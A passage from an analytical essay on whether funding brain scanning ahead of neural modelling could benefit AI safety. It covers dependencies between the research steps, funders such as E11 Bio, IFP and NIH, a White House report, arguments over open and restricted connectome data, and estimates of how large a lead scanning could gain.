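| Emulation comes too late to matter | Advanced AI arrives within about 20 years, with no long pause | AI progress stalls, or a moratorium lasts for years |

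The last two conclusions are easier to combine than they look. The essay also estimated that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by about 0.8 days, which is 0.0022 years. Suppose each extra year of preparation lowers the risk of catastrophe by r. The money then does more harm than good if:

0.0022 × r > 0.000003

On the essay's numbers, the harm from emulation research outweighs the benefit if an extra year of preparation would lower the risk from advanced AI by more than about 0.14 percentage points. Most people who worry about advanced AI would expect a year to lower it by more than that, so even these small numbers suggest that emulation research in general does slightly more harm than good. A project that only scans brains might be an exception. If it sped up AI a hundredth as much as the average and still brought emulation forward by 0.3 months, an extra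 year would have to lower the risk by 14 percentage points before the harm outweighed the benefit. But according to the essay, neural modelling will probably cause most of the delay, so a project limited to scanning would probably bring emulation forward by less than 0.3 months.

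## Can scanning be advanced without advancing neural modelling?

A project that only scans brains would be hard to set up in practice. Technicians can preserve, image and trace a brain without knowing how its neurons work, but someone has to decide which molecules the scan should show, and the only sure way to find out whether a finished scan contains enough information for an emulation is to run one. Several of the organisations that pay for scanning also hope that the maps will improve AI.

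### Where scanning depends on modelling

Some of the steps between a brain and a working emulation require knowledge of how neurons behave, and others do not:

| Step | What it needs from neural modelling | Can a project do it separately? |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the tissue, then cut or expand it | Nothing | Yes |
| Image the tissue and align the images | Nothing | Yes |
| Trace neurons and find synapses | Nothing, though it needs machine learning | Yes |
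| Check the map against the tissue | Nothing | Yes |
| Choose which molecules to label | Evidence about which ones affect a neuron's behaviour | Partly, by labelling more than may be necessary |
| Work out synaptic strengths and response times from structure | Recordings of neurons whose structure is also known | No |
| Check that the scan contains enough to run | A working model | No |
| Make the running brain learn | Rules for lasting change in synapses | Yes, by stopping before this step |

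A team can improve the first four steps without any theory of neurons. A microscope's speed doesn't depend on what the neurons do, and engineers can test tracing software by comparing its output with a human tracer's. IFP's published plan for mapping mammal brains includes an electron microscope to check the maps from cheaper light microscopes, and that check doesn't need a model of a neuron either.

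An accurate map can still lack something that a simulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a loop in which researchers build a model from a scan, compare it with the animal, and use the differences to decide what to measure next. For example, the smell circuits in the fly simulations showed runaway firing, probably because gap junctions were missing, which gives anyone planning the next fly scan a good reason to make gap junctions visible.

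A scanning team could try to avoid the loop by labelling everything that might matter, but the scanning time would grow quickly. Suppose each round of staining shows four proteins and needs its own pass through the microscope. Labelling 20 proteins then takes five passes, so a scan that would have taken seven microscope-years takes 35. The team would also have to guess which 20 of the brain's thousands of proteins to label. One scientist interviewed in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* wants to add the chemical signature of every connection to the wiring diagram, along with images of the whole animal's activity while it behaves, which no scan of dead tissue can provide.

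The strongest link between scanning and modelling is in the sixth row. Nobody can record most of the neurons in a mouse, so Zanichelli and colleagues propose inferring how a neuron behaves from its structure and molecules. Researchers would first collect activity recordings and structural and molecular data from the same small animals, such as worms or larval zebrafish. They would use these data to train a program to predict, for example, how quickly a neuron responds from its shape and ion channels. They could then apply the program to unrecorded mouse neurons. Without something like this, a mouse scan would be very hard to run as an emulation. But the trained program would itself be a neural model, so a project that made scans usable in this way would advance both scanning and modelling.

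Learning rules are a partial exception, and people who want scanning to come first worry about them most. An emulation with fixed synapses is enough to test whether a mouse scan predicts how the animal's neurons respond to a moving edge. A project could therefore do the modelling it needs to check its scans without modelling lasting plasticity. Anyone who wanted the simulated brain to learn would still have to wait for the learning rules.

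In contrast to a scanning-first approach, Zanichelli and colleagues recommend emulating small animals in detail before attempting mammals, partly to find out which details matter. Successful emulations would also help to justify the large sums that mammalian projects need. If funders wait for these emulations, mammalian scanning will depend on modelling for its budget as well as its methods.

### What funders pay for

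E11 Bio comes close to being a pure scanning project. Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* lists the project's goals as making brain maps cheaper and more accurate and adding molecular information to them. Convergent Research's job advertisement *Scientist, Light Sheet Microscopy* (February 2026) describes plans to scale the project's methods up to a whole mouse brain. Neither page lists simulation as a goal.

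A team that builds no models can still want others to build them. In December 2024 E11 Bio listed the possible benefits of a mouse connectome, and one sentence mentioned both AI safety and "blueprints for powerful brain-inspired AI systems" with abilities such as continual learning. Astera and Flourish are also pursuing continual learning, so E11 Bio's maps could help the research that worries advocates of scanning first.

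Convergent Research, E11 Bio's parent organisation, has also launched an organisation called Meridial with ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Meridial is building a microscope that follows synapses in living animals over time, including while they learn. It is not building models, but if the microscope works, it will help modellers by providing measurements they have lacked, of the same synapses before and after an animal learns something.

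Eon Systems, the company behind the walking fly, works on both mapping and simulation. Funding its scanning would also strengthen a team that wants to run the scans as simulations.

Public programmes in the United States mostly pay for mapping and the tools for it. NIH expects its BRAIN CONNECTS programme to last ten years, and its current call is for technologies that can map connections across whole brains. One grant, worth $4.3 million and running until May 2028 according to HigherGov, pays for the attempt to expand larger pieces of tissue. Other projects in the programme map parts of mouse and macaque brains (Tompa, 2023, *Projects launch to map brain connections in mouse and macaque*). The programme grew out of MICrONS, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. MICrONS began as an attempt to improve machine learning but led to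 a programme that mainly improves scanning, so a funder's original purpose is not a reliable guide to whether scanning or neural modelling will benefit.

These budgets are also unstable. Congress cut funding for the wider BRAIN Initiative by 40% in 2024, and a further 20% cut followed in March 2025, according to The New York Times. If the second cut applied to the already reduced budget, funding fell to 48% of its earlier level.

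### A safety proposal reaches the White House

IFP's plan is the clearest attempt to fund connectomics for the sake of AI safety. Adam Marblestone of Convergent Research and Andrew Payne of E11 Bio wrote it, and Byrnes has said he played some role in creating it. Marblestone and Payne ask Congress for $30 million a year for five years to map five brains from four species: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs and naked mole-rats live in large cooperative colonies, so comparing these animals might show which circuits produce different social instincts. IFP hopes AI developers could use such circuits as a reference when designing reward functions.

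The plan includes no money for running the maps as simulations. In that sense it puts scanning first, but its details do little to keep the results away from AI developers:

| Year | What the project would deliver |
|---|---|
| 1 | Microscopes and a public sample of ten cubic millimetres |
| 2 | A male mouse connectome with cell types and main neurotransmitters |
| 3 | Labels for the reward circuits, and an online viewer that any AI laboratory can query |
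| 4 | Three more species, and a public event to search the maps for useful circuits |
| 5 | Final datasets, and a workshop on treatments and brain-inspired computing |

The whole mouse brain, including the cortex, would be mapped a year before the reward circuits are labelled. IFP also promotes the maps as a template for energy-efficient chips and as a way to train students in brain-inspired AI. These additions make the plan easier to sell to Congress, but they weaken it as differential technology development. They would matter much less if Byrnes is right that a map of the cortex reveals almost nothing new about learning.

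The schedule is also very optimistic. The largest current projects aim for ten cubic millimetres, and IFP expects to produce that much in its first year. A mouse brain is about 50 times larger. The budget comes to $30 million per brain, far below earlier estimates for a mouse.

In July 2026 the idea appeared in *Science* (2026), a White House report on how the government should fund research. The report uses mammalian brain mapping as an example of work too large for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. It suggests that an X-Lab, a new kind of independent research team funded by the National Science Foundation, could map the reward and motivation circuits of several small mammals. It cites IFP's essay for the claim that these circuits could serve as a "biological reference architecture for building more robust systems" in AI.

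The report describes this laboratory as hypothetical. Government agencies had 90 days to submit plans for carrying out the report's recommendations, according to the University of Washington's *OSTP Releases “Science: A New Golden Age” Report*, but an agency could follow most of them without mapping any brains.

In The Transmitter's *Neuroscientists weigh in on White House proposal for “moonshot infrastructure” for connectomics*, Jason Shepherd of the University of Utah welcomes large projects but fears that they will take money from basic research. This could slow neural modelling, since small laboratories do much of the work on how synapses change. But it could also make scans less useful, since other small laboratories identify what groups of neurons in the hypothalamus do, and a map of the reward circuits would be very hard to interpret without their work.

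### Choosing tools, regions and species

Byrnes presented his 2023 essay *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* as a contribution to differential technology development. A funder who agrees with the essay could favour scanning in several ways, each with a weakness.

The simplest policy is to fund tools but not models. E11 Bio shows that a budget can follow this policy, but Meridial shows that a tool can be designed to uncover the missing learning rules. A better policy would consider what kind of data a tool produces. Microscopes for dead tissue produce snapshots, which reveal much more about learning if researchers trained the animals or recorded their neurons beforehand. A cautious funder could therefore pay only for scans of animals with no special training and no recordings.

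That would make the scans less useful for studying learning, but also for almost everything else. Much of the value of MICrONS, for example, comes from its recordings. The rule would also apply only to the funder's own projects. Once scanning is cheap, another laboratory can teach a mouse a maze and then scan its brain.

Choosing regions is more promising because it can save money. Suppose the hypothalamus, brainstem and nearby reward circuits make up a tenth of a mouse brain. Mapping only those regions would require imaging 50 cubic millimetres instead of 500, and the map would leave out nearly all of the cortex. If Byrnes is right about which regions matter, the funder would get most of the safety benefit at a tenth of the imaging cost.

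However, many axons that reach the hypothalamus start far away, and a partial map would show them entering but not where they came from. This is a serious loss, because Byrnes wants a connectome largely to find out where each group's signals come from. Cheaper, coarser maps of long-range connections could fill in some of the gaps. The other weakness is that the same microscopes and tracing software work on any region, so a laboratory that had finished the hypothalamus could then start on the cortex.

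The safest species to scan may be the least useful. Mouse cortex is already well studied, so AI developers would probably learn little new from another map of it. They might learn more from human cortex, but Byrnes most wants to understand human drives. IFP's choice of small mammals is a reasonable compromise. It could show how wiring differs between more and less sociable animals without scanning a human brain, but it would also fund the development of equipment that could later scan one.

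### Open and closed data

Outsiders quickly began using the MaleCNS map after its public release on 3 September 2026. Within a week, a hobbyist had connected the simulated brain to a video game. In October, Cho and colleagues used the wiring for machine learning, and in November, Muñoz Arias tested whether the wiring could make a simulated fly stand, walk and fly. Once a map is public, its makers have no practical way to control whether people use it for medicine, emulation or AI.

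Researchers quickly used the map in simulations, but that doesn't mean neural modelling advanced quickly. Most of these simulations took their equations from the 2024 brain model by Shiu and colleagues, and none of them discovered a learning rule. They contributed to neural modelling mainly by showing where the existing approach fails. Releasing the map six months later would probably have delayed those findings by about six months.

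Openness also helps researchers correct mistakes. Minnick and colleagues described their methods, so Muñoz Arias was able to show that a constant number could replace the brain in their smell-following flies. Eon released no paper or code with its first claims, so critics had much less to check. If data and methods stay private, weak results stay accepted for longer, and funders may spend money based on them.

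A funder who restricted data to keep scanning ahead of modelling could slow both. According to the NIH BRAIN Initiative, the online tools from MICrONS let other scientists help with proofreading, and another team used them to reconstruct a sample of human brain. E11 Bio has released software for processing microscope images and put a dataset in a public archive. A closed project would lose this kind of help, or at least could not share its own improvements.

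Restricting data would also hinder medical research. IFP describes autism, schizophrenia and major depression as disorders in which the brain's long-range wiring may be subtly different. Researchers would need a map of healthy wiring for comparison, and many work in small laboratories that would struggle to get restricted data.

Any restriction on who can use the maps would go against current policy. The Human Genome Project, which the White House report holds up as a model for brain mapping, required participating laboratories to release their data immediately. The report's guidance for the 2028 budget also directs agencies to make scientific datasets accessible for training AI. A government-funded project would find it difficult to keep its maps from AI companies, so a restricted project would probably need private funding.

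It would then have to keep the data secure. The raw images of a mouse brain would fill about an exabyte, which is hard to copy without anyone noticing, but a thief would not need the images. At 100 bits per synapse, the wiring takes up:

2.3 × 10^11 × 100 / 8 = 2.9 × 10^12 bytes

This is about three terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Running the stolen map might take a few hundred AI chips, which would stop most hobbyists but not an AI company.

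Keeping a whole project secret would be harder still. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and that the total is probably below 5,000 even with related fields included. People in such a small field move between organisations and take what they know with them. Philip Shiu, for example, led the 2024 brain model, helped write the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, and now heads engineering at Eon.

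The benefit of restricting a map depends on what it contains. If AI developers would learn little from a map of mouse cortex, keeping it private achieves little and holds back a lot of science. Byrnes's opponent in the September 2026 debate thinks that publishing a connectome probably makes partial emulations significantly easier. Even so, the case for restriction is weak for flies, whose maps are already public. It is strongest for human cortex, because a human map could give AI developers new ideas and would record a particular person's brain. No one can yet scan a whole human cortex, so funders have time to set rules before the first map exists. They could publish maps of the hypothalamus and brainstem and let only approved researchers use the map of the cortex.

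### How large a lead could scanning gain?

Funding scanning can change its speed relative to modelling, but it does not stop anyone from modelling, and in the worst case it speeds up modelling too. *NeuroAI for AI safety*, a 2024 roadmap by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, considered seven ways neuroscience might make AI safer, ranging from borrowing the brain's reward functions to simulating neurons in detail. It concluded that progress in one speeds up progress in the others.

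The size of this spillover matters. Suppose scanning and modelling would each take 15 more years, and extra money brings scanning forward by five:

| Modelling speeds up by | Scanning finishes in | Modelling finishes in | Scanning's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 10 years | 15 years | 5 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 14 years | 4 years |
| 3 years | 10 years | 12 years | 2 years |
| 5 years | 10 years | 10 years | None |

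In the second row, scanning gains a four-year lead, but AI developers also get the brain's rules a year earlier. Someone who mainly wants emulation to arrive soon after those rules might accept this, but someone who mainly wants more time before brain-like AI would not, even though the order of the two technologies has improved. The trade-off is much worse in the third row, where scanning gains a two-year lead but AI developers get the rules three years earlier.

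Scanning dead tissue probably reveals little about learning rules. Neither the MICrONS map nor the fly simulations have revealed one so far. A project that trained its animals or recorded their neurons before scanning them would reveal more, and Meridial's microscope would reveal more still.

A single funder could make a noticeable difference in such a small field. According to *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier*, focused research organisations, which are temporary non-profits such as E11 Bio, usually start with $50 million to $100 million for five to seven years. One that size could speed up imaging and tracing considerably without paying for any research into plasticity, so a modest shift in favour of scanning is plausible.

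A lasting separation between scanning and neural modelling is not possible, because none of these measures holds modelling back for long and other funders are paying to speed it up. Astera alone plans to spend about $100 million a year on brain-inspired AI, more than three times the annual budget in IFP's proposal. Flourish reportedly expects a breakthrough by about 2031. If IFP's project began in 2027 and met every deadline, it would finish in 2032 with scans of five small mammals' brains but no human brain. If Flourish is right, developers would have the brain's rules long before anyone had a human scan. Even if the breakthrough took much longer, human scanning would finish first only if funders sped it up a great deal.
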